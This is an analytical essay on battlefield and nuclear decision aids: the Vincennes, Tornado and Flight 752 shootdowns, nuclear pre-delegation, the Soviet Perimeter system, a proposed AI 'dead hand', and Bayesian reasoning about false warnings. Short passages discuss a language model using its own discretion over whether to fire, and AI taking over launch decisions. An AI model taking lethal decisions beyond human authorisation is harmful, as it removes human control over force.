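Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the battery's crew. The inquiry's main criticism of the software was that its criteria were not tailored to the missiles Iraq was known to have. Tailoring them would have excluded more friendly aircraft without requiring the crew to wait.

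### Flight 752 over Tehran

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and then put its air defences on high alert for a counterattack. At 06:12 Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main airport. The crew of a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

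Iran's investigators later said that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its radar with north. They put the error at 107 degrees in July 2020, as Janes reported, and at 105 degrees in their final report. An error of this kind leaves distances correct but shifts every bearing by the same angle. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, which was south-east of the crew, but it would have seemed to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

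The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives Iran's account of the shootdown. The operator detected the airliner at 06:13:56 and judged it a threat. At 06:14:19 the operator tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The operator fired twenty seconds later, and a second missile followed after another half minute. Iranian officials said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Firing without confirmation broke Iran's own procedures, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020).

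Canada's investigators found nothing to contradict this account's claims that the operator misidentified the airliner and fired without approval, and they found no sign that anyone had planned the attack. But they objected that the account put nearly all the blame on one operator.

Iran says the misalignment arose when the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54. Four other airliners left the same airport between then and Flight 752's departure. If the radar had been on, each should have appeared in the wrong place, giving the operator and the commanders four chances to notice the error. Iran says the vehicle was on standby until 06:07, which would explain why nobody noticed. Canada's investigators found it hard to believe that Iran had left the vehicle inactive for over an hour while expecting an American attack. They added that such a short move does not normally require realignment,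 so Iran still has to explain how the error arose.

The Canadians could not confirm that the operator had tried to call the coordination centre. They found no evidence of jamming. If communications did fail, overload seemed a more plausible cause, either because the network lacked capacity or because staff at the other end could not keep up. An operator waiting for an answer would have had difficulty telling these causes apart.

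Iran's account also does not explain why the information it already had did not reach the vehicle. Iran said its military had approved the airliner's departure and was receiving civil radar data at a coordination centre. The misalignment should not have changed the altitude or speed on the operator's display, although the Canadians did not know how precise the altitude reading was. They also could not establish whether the vehicle had an IFF system that could query an airliner, and some Russian military systems use a different radio band.

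An unnamed senior Ukrainian official also objected to Iran's July 2020 account, calling it "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story so often, according to SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*. Iran's final report suggested that the airline should have followed events on social media and taken precautions. The airline replied that Iran had not warned it or its crew. An American notice that barred US airlines from the area had not gone to Ukraine.

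Canada was an interested party because 55 of its citizens died, and its report relies partly on classified information that outsiders cannot check. Canadian investigators also had no access to the vehicle's recorders or the operator. But the report's argument about the four earlier flights depends only on their departure times, and Iran could answer it by releasing the recordings.

### What a better aid could have caught

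| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | Flight 752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sensors measured | A steady climb and a civil code | A descending aircraft with no IFF reply | An airliner, probably at a false bearing |
| What the system displayed | "F-14" on shared screens; altitude only on consoles | An anti-radiation missile approaching | Probably an unidentified target from the south-west |
| What the crew believed | A fighter was diving to attack | A missile was coming for their radar | A cruise missile was approaching |
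| Whom they could not ask | The pilot; air traffic control; a superior with separate data | Headquarters, except through a relay | The coordination centre, by Iran's account |
| Time to decide | 3 min 40 s from the captain's first awareness | About 1 min | 43 s from detection to launch |
| What a better aid could have caught | The false descent; the stray code | A match with an overly broad profile | The misalignment |
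| What an aid could not fix | Fear of attack; unanswered warnings | Self-defence rules; training to fire early | Open airspace beside missiles on high alert |

The Vincennes errors were the easiest to fix with software. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. An aid could also have attached the evidence to the "F-14" label, such as "one reply, three minutes ago, not matched to this track". Track numbering also needed attention, because the airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131 during its approach. When an operator later called up 4474 for five seconds, the console showed a different aircraft 110 miles away. Fogarty found no sign that this caused the false altitude reports, but it easily could have in a noisy control room.

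A clearer display of the same conclusion would not have helped the Tornado, because the conclusion was wrong. The air-defence crew needed the reasons behind it. A screen could have shown them that the track fitted a general missile profile, that Mode 4 had gone unanswered and that nobody had tried Mode 1. A crew trained to trust the machine probably would not have read all that in one minute, whereas tighter criteria for classifying a track as a missile would have worked without the crew having to read anything.

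A computer can easily detect a misaligned radar if it has another source of aircraft positions to compare with the radar's. Airliners broadcast their own positions, and OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* notes that Flight 752's transponder was transmitting. With a receiver on the vehicle, a computer could have made this comparison. If every airliner was off by about 105 degrees, the fault had to be in the radar, and the crew could have learned this without a link to headquarters. An enemy could fake the broadcasts, so a match should not by itself clear an aircraft as harmless, but a large mismatch would be a good reason to recheck the alignment before firing.

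### Rules, training and alert levels

Crews would have been under the same pressure to fire even with a better display. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the United States revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Commanders had also warned Vincennes of possible Iranian attacks around the 4 July holiday. Crowe pointed out in his review of the inquiry that the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label.

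Experience had the same effect on the crew. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. Crews therefore had plenty of practice in challenging Iranian military aircraft but hardly any in recognising when they had challenged an airliner. Fogarty proposed missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners and transmit civil codes. Fifteen years later, the UK Ministry of Defence found a similar gap in the training of Patriot crews, who had learned to recognise generic threats but not to identify false alarms.

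Closing the airspace over Tehran would have protected Flight 752 more reliably than any change to the missile operator's screen, because a misaligned radar and a failed communications link could not have endangered a plane that never took off. Iran instead relied on the military to approve each departure, which protected the airliner only if every missile crew could match an approved flight to a dot on its radar.

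Similar mistakes have continued. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. Three days later an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the plane.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. All three crews had longer than that, and more time would have helped only if they had received new evidence. The group's point about diagnosing mistakes is stronger. Aegis and Patriot followed written rules, so investigators could trace what the machines had done and, in the Tornado's case, identify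 which criteria were too broad. A machine-learning model that misclassified a Tornado as a missile might have no such rule to find and correct.

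## Who may use force when higher command cannot be reached?

A commander who cannot reach a superior may use the force that the superior authorised beforehand and, usually, the force that self-defence requires. Iran's procedures did not allow the missile operator near Tehran to fire at Flight 752 without confirmation, even if the call to the coordination centre failed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was operating under rules that let it fire in self-defence without asking anyone.

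Governments have worked hardest on this question for nuclear weapons, because an enemy might start a war by killing everyone authorized to order their use. From the 1950s, the United States secretly gave a few senior officers conditional permission to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system to pass on a launch order after its leaders had died, and British prime ministers have left a letter of instructions in a submarine's safe.

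### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must work whenever the rightful authority orders their use, and never at any other time. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain that measures serving one of these demands often endanger the other. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer from launching a missile also stops a loyal officer whose superiors died before sending the code. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilian leaders control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. In the United States, that control belongs to the president alone. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, describes the command system as the link between the forces and the president's "sole authority" to use them.

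The US military measures part of the "always" side. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), US Strategic Command's testing rules include "the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and then do everything needed to release the weapon. Exercises with test messages can provide this figure, but not a similar one for "never", because an officer who might one day launch without orders could pass every exercise until then.

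### Succession, devolution and pre-delegation

If the president dies, succession passes the whole office to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. A nuclear attack could kill many of these people at once, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Devolution transfers only military command, first to the secretary of defense and then down through senior officers. It is quicker, but its legal basis is weak. If communications with one official failed, came back and failed again, devolution could also produce what Feaver and Geers call "multiple presidents".

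Under pre-delegation, the president decides in advance which commanders may use which weapons, and when. Feaver and Geers prefer this to the alternatives because the commander is carrying out the president's own order. The president can make the conditions as narrow as necessary and take back control when contact returns. Pre-delegation also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive any attack would be prohibitively expensive. Naval captains sailed for centuries with similar orders, which covered the months when nobody could reach them.

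In practice, officials combined these arrangements. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes of a White House meeting in March 1964. If commanders could reach neither the president nor a vice president, power was to pass to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The country had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next.

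Pre-delegation works only if the commander already holds everything needed to launch, which also allows that commander to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below. This danger grows with the number of people who hold the power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each authorised commander has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a crisis.

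| Authorised commanders | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least one launches wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| 14 | 99.99% | 1.4% |

Increasing the number of commanders who may use force from one to seven makes it much more likely that one of them can act when force is needed. Going from seven to fourteen barely improves that chance but doubles the risk that force is used when it shouldn't be. These estimates assume that each commander survives or makes mistakes independently of the others, but a large attack or a shared false alarm could affect many of them at once.

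### Eisenhower's conditional rule

President Eisenhower approved the advance use of nuclear weapons against air attack in April 1956, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. A broader authorisation followed in May 1957, and officials then spent more than two years drafting instructions for individual commanders. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording. In 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the finished instructions.

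The instructions applied only if an attack was of a listed kind and there was no time or no means to get a decision from the president. The list included missiles fired at the United States from a submarine and a major assault on an area that large American forces occupied abroad, but not minor clashes. As Burr notes, it made no general distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the American commander in Europe could have answered a tank invasion with nuclear weapons.

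The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required each commander to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Strategic Air Command (SAC) could retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States only after it had authenticated the attack by procedures the president had approved and found it impossible to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

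The version for the Atlantic fleet's commander, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, covers loss of contact in more detail. The commander had to identify every possible backup channel in advance and be ready to use it. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible.

That sentence allowed a commander to treat silence as proof of an attack, but only after searching thoroughly for another explanation. A later cross-reference suggests that the same search also served to authenticate an attack before retaliation, though censors have removed too much of the text for anyone outside the government to be sure. If this reading is right, the rule's safety depended heavily on the backup channels being separate, and in 1961 SAC's duplicate lines turned out not to be.

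A commander's authority depended on the kind of attack. The National Security Archive has published the details from a 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, for President Johnson.

| Situation | Duty to contact the president | Permitted force |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threatening the United States | None | Nuclear weapons against those targets, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
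| Major attack on US forces overseas | "Make every effort" that would not endanger the command | Nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | The same | SAC attacks Soviet territory |

In the second case, the ban on striking Soviet territory was meant to keep a battle over Berlin, for example, from automatically becoming a world war. Soviet commanders might not have observed the same limit.

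Finally, the authority expired as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor. The Atlantic commander also had to warn bomber crews that they might receive a recall order on the way to their targets. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so this part of the rule lost much of its value as missiles replaced bombers.

Eisenhower trusted the top commanders to respect these limits. General Curtis LeMay, who led SAC for most of the 1950s, gave some reason to doubt that they would. Feaver and Geers recount that LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if the Russians were massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The instructions Eisenhower later approved covered attacks but not preparations for them.

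Eisenhower also worried that authority would spread downwards. Daniel Ellsberg, who had questioned commanders in the field for the Pentagon, later claimed that it had. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (The Press, 1977) reports him saying that in 1960 a major at Kunsan in South Korea had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action". Ellsberg was recalling what the major believed, and the major may have been wrong about his authority. But even a mistaken belief would have been dangerous if Kunsan had lost its radio link.

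### The 1968 changes and later practice

By 1968 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records Defense Secretary Clark Clifford telling Johnson on 14 October that, if the president was dead or missing when an attack came, the instructions required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. They applied even if only one of the two had attacked, or if the attack was small or accidental.

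Clifford proposed letting commanders respond against only one country and on a limited scale. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The instructions would also be split into two documents, the second a reference list of nuclear agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the new orders the next day.

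Johnson had approved the earlier version in 1964 after McNamara reviewed it, so the flaw was missed in at least one review at the highest level. Secrecy probably helped it last, since few people could read the orders and Johnson publicly denied during the 1964 election campaign that any such authority existed. No one ever had to carry out the orders either, so the flaw was never exposed in use.

Later practice is much less clear. Feaver and Geers report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke some or all of the delegations. But *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (Bracken, 2020) lists pre-delegation among the procedures the United States clarified in the 1980s. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether pre-delegation survived or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it.

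Bracken's account of 11 September 2001 shows how contact can fail without a nuclear attack, or even an attack aimed at communications. An exercise that day involved loading live nuclear weapons onto B-52 bombers at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The president's aircraft had left Florida in a hurry and was heading for the same base to refuel. The Pentagon wanted to raise the alert level but, in Bracken's telling, needed approval from the president and could not reach him. When Vladimir Putin asked for reassurance about the alert, the White House could not reach the president either. Bracken concludes that drills and experience matter more than better software, since no complex system performs well in unforeseen conditions.

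### Perimeter, stage by stage

Soviet leaders feared the same kind of attack but disliked the American remedy of pre-delegation. Blair (2014) writes that it was unacceptable in a political culture of centralised control, so the Soviets dug deep bunkers and automated retaliation instead. The automated system was named Perimeter but is often called the "Dead Hand". In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) worked out how it operated by interviewing Russians who had designed and run it, and he checked key details with American officials.

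| Stage | What happens | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation | In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles | Other accounts agree that leaders had to switch the system on |
| 2. Detection | Equipment registers nuclear explosions nearby and a break in contact with the General Staff | Witnesses disagree on whether an automatic trigger entered service |
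| 3. Launch order | The bunker sends an order to special command rockets | Disputed: people may have made this decision |
| 4. Relay | The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order | US intelligence tracked a test in 1984 |
| 5. Retaliation | Nuclear missiles launch without any action by their local crews | One missile launched in the test; the wider claim rests on Blair's interviews |

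Blair calls the activation signal a "fail deadly" message, because after it arrives, losing contact with Moscow helps to bring about a launch.

In the test on 13 November 1984, a command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and relayed an order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence saw two missiles about 40 minutes apart. This is good evidence that the relay worked, but it doesn't settle the question of the third stage, because the rockets would have flown the same way whether a sensor or an officer had started them.

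The best evidence on the third stage comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with Soviet officials in the early 1990s. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile engineer Viktor Surikov recalled that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) adds that General Andrian Danilevich also said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several other interviewees said the trigger was in place and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

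Surikov's account is strong evidence because engineers rarely invent the rejection of their own designs, though the record is the interviewer's notes rather than a transcript. Some of the disagreement may be about terminology, since people use "Dead Hand" for both the command rockets, which certainly existed, and the sensors that might have launched them.

According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, the journalist David Hoffman says that three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker would have had to decide whether to launch the rockets. Blair's version also has a small team in the bunker, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The two accounts therefore differ on whether the people in the bunker were entitled to refuse. Hoffman's is probably closer to the truth, since it fits better with the accounts of Surikov and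 Danilevich. It is still hard to know how free three officers would have felt to refuse with the system switched on, no word from Moscow and the instruments showing explosions.

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who both knew the system, say Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to a Wired passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning looked doubtful. This purpose would explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, since a system can reassure its owners even if the enemy doesn't know about it and so isn't deterred. However, Blair says that the Soviets also adopted a policy of launching on warning, which suggests that Perimeter did not reassure them enough. Podvig's view that they would have waited for nuclear explosions fits Yarynich and Zheleznyakov's account better.

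American missile silos have a feature that sounds similar. According to The War Zone, launch crews must answer a prompt every six hours, and if they don't respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept launch commands from an airborne command post. The missiles still need a valid code, and the aircraft are not routinely in the air sending one. A missed response therefore changes where a launch order can come from but is never treated as an order itself.

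### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain has used a simpler method. In a note to their chapter, Feaver and Geers describe the "Letter of Last Resort", a handwritten letter from the prime minister that gives the commander of a nuclear-armed submarine instructions for a nuclear war. The letter normally stays locked in a safe and is destroyed at the end of the tour, presumably unread.

Eisenhower's instructions left commanders to make a choice under stated conditions, whereas a British prime minister can make the choice in advance by letter. The prime minister may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the matter to the submarine's commander. The letters' existence is public but their contents are secret, so an enemy can't tell which option the prime minister chose. Feaver and Geers see this as an answer to the awkward question of how much to reveal about pre-delegation. A government that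 reveals nothing deters nobody, but revealing too much lets an enemy look for a way to defeat the plan.

The letter's drawback is that a prime minister may write it years before the attack, without knowing who the enemy will be or whether the attack will be an accident. The 1968 American revision dealt with these possibilities, but a short, flat order to retaliate would give a commander no guidance on them. Someone also has to conclude that the government is gone before opening the safe, and the crew of a hidden submarine has few ways to check.

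### Mission command

Conventional forces routinely lose contact with headquarters, and they operate under much looser rules when they do. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation as well as the task, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. If the situation changes and they can't ask for new orders, they may depart from the plan to serve that purpose.

Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that a supply convoy can cross it. The radio fails, and the captain then sees the convoy turn off towards a ford two kilometres upstream. Following the order literally would keep the company at the empty bridge, but a captain who knows the order's purpose would move to protect the ford. The rules of engagement and the laws of war still apply, so the captain may not shell a village across the border just because doing so might help the convoy.

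Feaver and Geers quote a retired American general, David Deptula, who recommended that commanders "delegate engagement authority to the lowest possible level". Nuclear policy has gone the other way because the consequences of error differ so much. If the captain guesses wrong, the company is in the wrong place and people may die, but headquarters can send new orders when the radio works again. Eisenhower nevertheless wanted something of the same shared understanding, so he asked the Pentagon to brief the authorised commanders in person to ensure they were "of one mind" about the letter and spirit of their instructions.

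### What software can copy

Much of Eisenhower's rule would be easy to program. Software can time an outage, try every backup channel in order, check a target against a permitted list and stop when a valid message arrives. It might be better than people at stopping. Feaver and Geers expect that returning authority to civilians would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis, when a commander might be in the middle of a battle.

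The instructions limited nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity", which someone has to judge. They also permitted commanders to use the weapons but did not require it. A program that fires whenever its conditions are true turns that permission into an order. Designers can add conditions for holding back, but only for situations they have thought of. Furtherance did not allow for an accidental attack by one country, and a program would have followed its orders against both countries.

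A modern language model could consider circumstances that nobody listed, and it can decline a request, so it comes closer to an officer's discretion than any fixed rule does. But its refusals depend on its training, which its owners can change, and on the data it receives, which an enemy can falsify. A model might reason its way to doubting an alarm, as Petrov did in 1983, but predicting when it would do so would require a great deal of testing.

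An officer knows before acting that a court may ask for an explanation afterwards. When a program fires, the people who wrote its conditions, the officials who approved them and whoever switched it on share responsibility. A government could make one official answerable for switching it on, but that official would have decided before knowing the facts, like a prime minister writing a letter of last resort. Replacing several commanders with copies of one program also removes the chance that one of them will disagree about a strange warning, because copies given the same data will probably all make the same mistake.

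LeMay's case is the best argument on the other side because it shows that officers can use their discretion to exceed orders as well as to refuse them. A fixed program would not exceed its instructions out of zeal. This supports having software enforce the checks, such as requiring a commander to try every channel first, but not taking the decision away from the commander.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

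In August 2019 two retired American officers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own AI-based "dead hand". Lowther (2019) restated the case that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* and complained that critics had misrepresented it.

Lowther starts from the problem of "attack time compression". Hypersonic gliders and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time between detection and impact, and cyber attacks or electromagnetic pulses could cut communications before the president has given an order. Today the sequence is to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. Lowther doubts that newer versions of the present equipment will make this fast enough. He thinks the order may become decide, detect, direct, with leaders choosing the response beforehand and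 a machine recognising the attack. AI was one of four options in the original article. Lowther points out that people also make mistakes, through stress and groupthink, and that layers of security have prevented disaster so far, which an AI system would need as well.

The replies were mostly hostile. Motherboard, a technology site, called the plan "a terrible idea". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, includes a more substantial objection. One panelist argued that responding slowly to a nuclear escalation can be useful, because it leaves time for diplomacy and other human contacts to calm the crisis.

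The main question is whether American retaliation has to be fast. The War Zone notes that missile submarines form the core of the force meant to survive a first strike. If the submarines survive, someone needs the authority to order retaliation, perhaps hours later, and pre-delegation or succession can provide that without AI. Lowther replies that the new weapons threaten the forces and communications on which a second strike depends. If Lowther is right, the case for speed is stronger, but so is the case for building communications and submarines that are harder to destroy.

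Even then, a faster decision needs reliable evidence. A machine that acted within five minutes on what NORAD's screens showed in November 1979 would have launched before officers had ruled out an attack. AI has advanced about as quickly as Lowther expected, but a more capable system could still be wrong if it had only false data and no time to check it independently. Lowther's point about layers further weakens the proposal, because the protective layers in the false alarms were separate sensors and officers in other command posts, and many of these would be gone or out of contact when a dead hand was supposed to take over.

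### Pledges of human control

The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not make those decisions. Both commitments are political statements rather than treaties.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi reached their agreement easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to hand over important decisions. That is probably right about Biden and Xi, but the Soviet record makes it a poor general rule. Soviet leaders moved towards automation because they did not trust their generals with launch authority. Two senior officials approved Surikov's design before a marshal stopped it. Even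 if a pledge doesn't change what the government making it would do, it may still restrain a later government.

The pledges also cover only the final step. The Federation of American Scientists' report says AI is already used in some parts of nuclear command and communications, and lists eight areas where it could be used, from maintenance to early warning and advice to the president. Participants thought that using AI for research carried less risk, while using it for decision support could carry extreme risk. In March 2026 the report still listed setting explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions as a task for governments. It also suggested that AI companies set their own red lines against putting their systems in charge of a launch.

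A promise of human control also doesn't specify which human must have control. A president who takes four minutes to approve the option that an AI system ranked first would satisfy it. So would a general acting under secret instructions from years earlier, or Hoffman's three duty officers in their bunker.

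## What can an aid conclude from missing, old or false data?

A single warning of a rare event is usually false, even from a good sensor, and a link that goes dead has usually just broken. An aid can still learn something from both. How much it can learn depends on how often attacks happen, how often ordinary faults produce the same signs, and whether sources that agree could all be wrong for the same reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies the effect of these factors. The attack rates in the examples below are assumptions, because nobody knows the real ones.

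### One warning, then two

In 1980, NORAD officials attributed about 2.5 false warnings a year to equipment errors. If that rate held, the chance of a real attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, and the system never missed one, officers would see about 2,500 false warnings and one real one over 1,000 years. A warning with no other evidence would therefore be real about once in 2,500 cases.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

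P(attack | warning) = P(attack) × P(warning | attack) ÷ P(warning)

The vertical bar means "given". For rare events, yearly rates are easier to use. If *a* is the expected number of attacks a year, *d* the chance that an attack produces a warning and *f* the number of false warnings a year, the chance that a warning is real is

*ad* / (*ad* + *f*)

which here is 0.001 / 2.501, or 0.04 per cent.

People often ignore *a* and look only at the sensor's error rate. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) illustrates this mistake with a search for signals from alien civilisations. Out of a million radio signals, ten are artificial, and an algorithm classifies both kinds correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. It flags about ten artificial signals and 1,000 natural ones, so a flagged signal has only a 1 per cent chance of being artificial. Someone who forgot how rare such signals are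 would put the chance at 99.9 per cent.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If it also detects every real attack and repeats one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false warnings, it would confirm 2.5 of the 2,500 false warnings and the one real attack. The chance that a double warning meant a real attack would then be 1 in 3.5, or about 29 per cent.

If 10 per cent of the false warnings come from a fault that affects both sensors, such as an error in a computer that handles the data from each, there will be 250 more false double warnings. The chance that a double warning means a real attack then falls to about 0.4 per cent. A better second sensor would hardly help, because even if it otherwise erred alongside the first only once in a million times, the shared fault would still produce those 250 warnings.

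RAND, an American research organisation, points out that requiring both satellites and radars to detect an event does not screen out errors that arise outside them, such as those the faulty chip caused in 1980. Designers therefore need to identify what their sources share, which might be a power supply, a clock, a map or satellite navigation. Two image-recognition models can also share a fault if their developers trained them on the same mislabelled pictures.

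### Repeated reports and decoys

Most military evidence arrives a piece at a time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, recommends updating the probability of a crisis as each signal comes in. The analyst judges how likely each signal would be with and without a crisis, and does not have to model a whole period of signals at once.

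This method goes wrong if an aid counts one piece of evidence several times. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a missile launcher is in a certain wood, and that a report of a launcher there is ten times as likely if there is one as if there is not. Three independent reports raise the chance to 91 per cent. If all three came from the same drone video, they should count as one report, and the chance is only 9 per cent. An aid that combines intelligence summaries can easily make this mistake, because the summaries may no longer include the original sources of their information.

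An enemy can deliberately make sensors agree on something false. Suppose there are 10 real launchers and 40 inflatable copies that look identical in photographs. Only one in five of the objects that an image classifier finds will be real, however well it recognises a launcher's shape. Adding a heat sensor that mistakes one in ten cold decoys for a launcher improves this to 10 real launchers out of 14. If the enemy puts a heater in every decoy, the figure goes back to one in five. The two sensors are still physically independent, but the enemy has caused both to make the same error.

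### What silence means

When an aid has no report of a launcher, its conclusion should depend on whether a sensor looked and found nothing or never looked. If a drone searches 100 valleys, half of which contain a launcher, and finds 80 per cent of the launchers, it will report 60 valleys as empty, and 10 of those will contain a launcher it missed. A report of an empty valley therefore lowers the chance of a launcher from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the drone's link failed before the search, the chance is still 50 per cent. A commander can't tell these two cases apart on a map that leaves the valley blank in both.

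A dead link can also be evidence of an attack, since an attacker may have cut it. Suppose a warning link has ten ordinary outages a year and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of cutting it. At the same attack rate as before, one per 1,000 years, the link would have 10,000 ordinary outages and an average of 0.9 outages from attacks in that time. About one outage in 11,000 would come from an attack.

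Two simultaneous outages are much more alarming than one if the links fail independently. Suppose each of two links fails ten times a year for ten minutes at a time. Independent failures would overlap only about four times in 1,000 years, so a double outage would mean an attack almost one time in five. But if both links pass through one junction that fails once in ten years, there would be 100 more harmless double outages over the same period, and the chance that a double outage means an attack would fall below 1 per cent.

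Strategic Air Command's duplicate lines failed together in this way in 1961. Fryklund adds that American intelligence believed the Soviet Union then had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States, and would ensure its own destruction by attacking. That estimate made an attack unlikely to begin with, and was as relevant as anything on the signal board.

An outage is much less alarming when it has a known natural cause. On 23 May 1967, interference disrupted American missile-warning radars. According to National Geographic, officers had less than 30 minutes to determine whether the interference was natural or Soviet jamming to hide an attack. Air Force space-weather officers were trying to persuade their superiors that a solar storm was responsible while Strategic Air Command was preparing more aircraft for launch, according to the space physicist Delores Knipp, quoted by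 CBS News. An aid could show everyone a storm warning beside the outage, but it should not dismiss the outage altogether, because an enemy could take advantage of a storm.

Aids also need good records of ordinary failures, since the calculation depends on how often they happen. The Nautilus Institute describes a US Strategic Command instruction that covers both confirmation by two types of sensor and the reporting of outages in warning systems.

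### How a crisis changes the answer

An attack is more likely in a crisis. The table compares the calm-year examples with a month-long crisis with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, also an invented figure. Ordinary faults occur at the same yearly rate in every row except the last.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, calm year | Chance of attack, month-long crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor's warning | 0.04% | 4.6% |
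| Two sensors, unrelated errors | 29% | 98% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false warnings shared | 0.4% | 32% |
| Link outage | 0.009% | 1.1% |
| Link outage, ten times as many harmless outages | 0.0009% | 0.1% |

The last row shows how jamming changes the evidence. A nervous enemy may jam radars to hide troop movements or test the defences, without intending to attack. If it often jams for these reasons, each outage is weaker evidence of an attack. An enemy that plans to attack could also jam every night for a month so that the defenders stop paying attention.

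The 98 per cent figure is the most dangerous in the table. An aid could calculate it correctly, and the figure would still be wrong by a factor of three if one in ten false warnings had an undiscovered shared cause.

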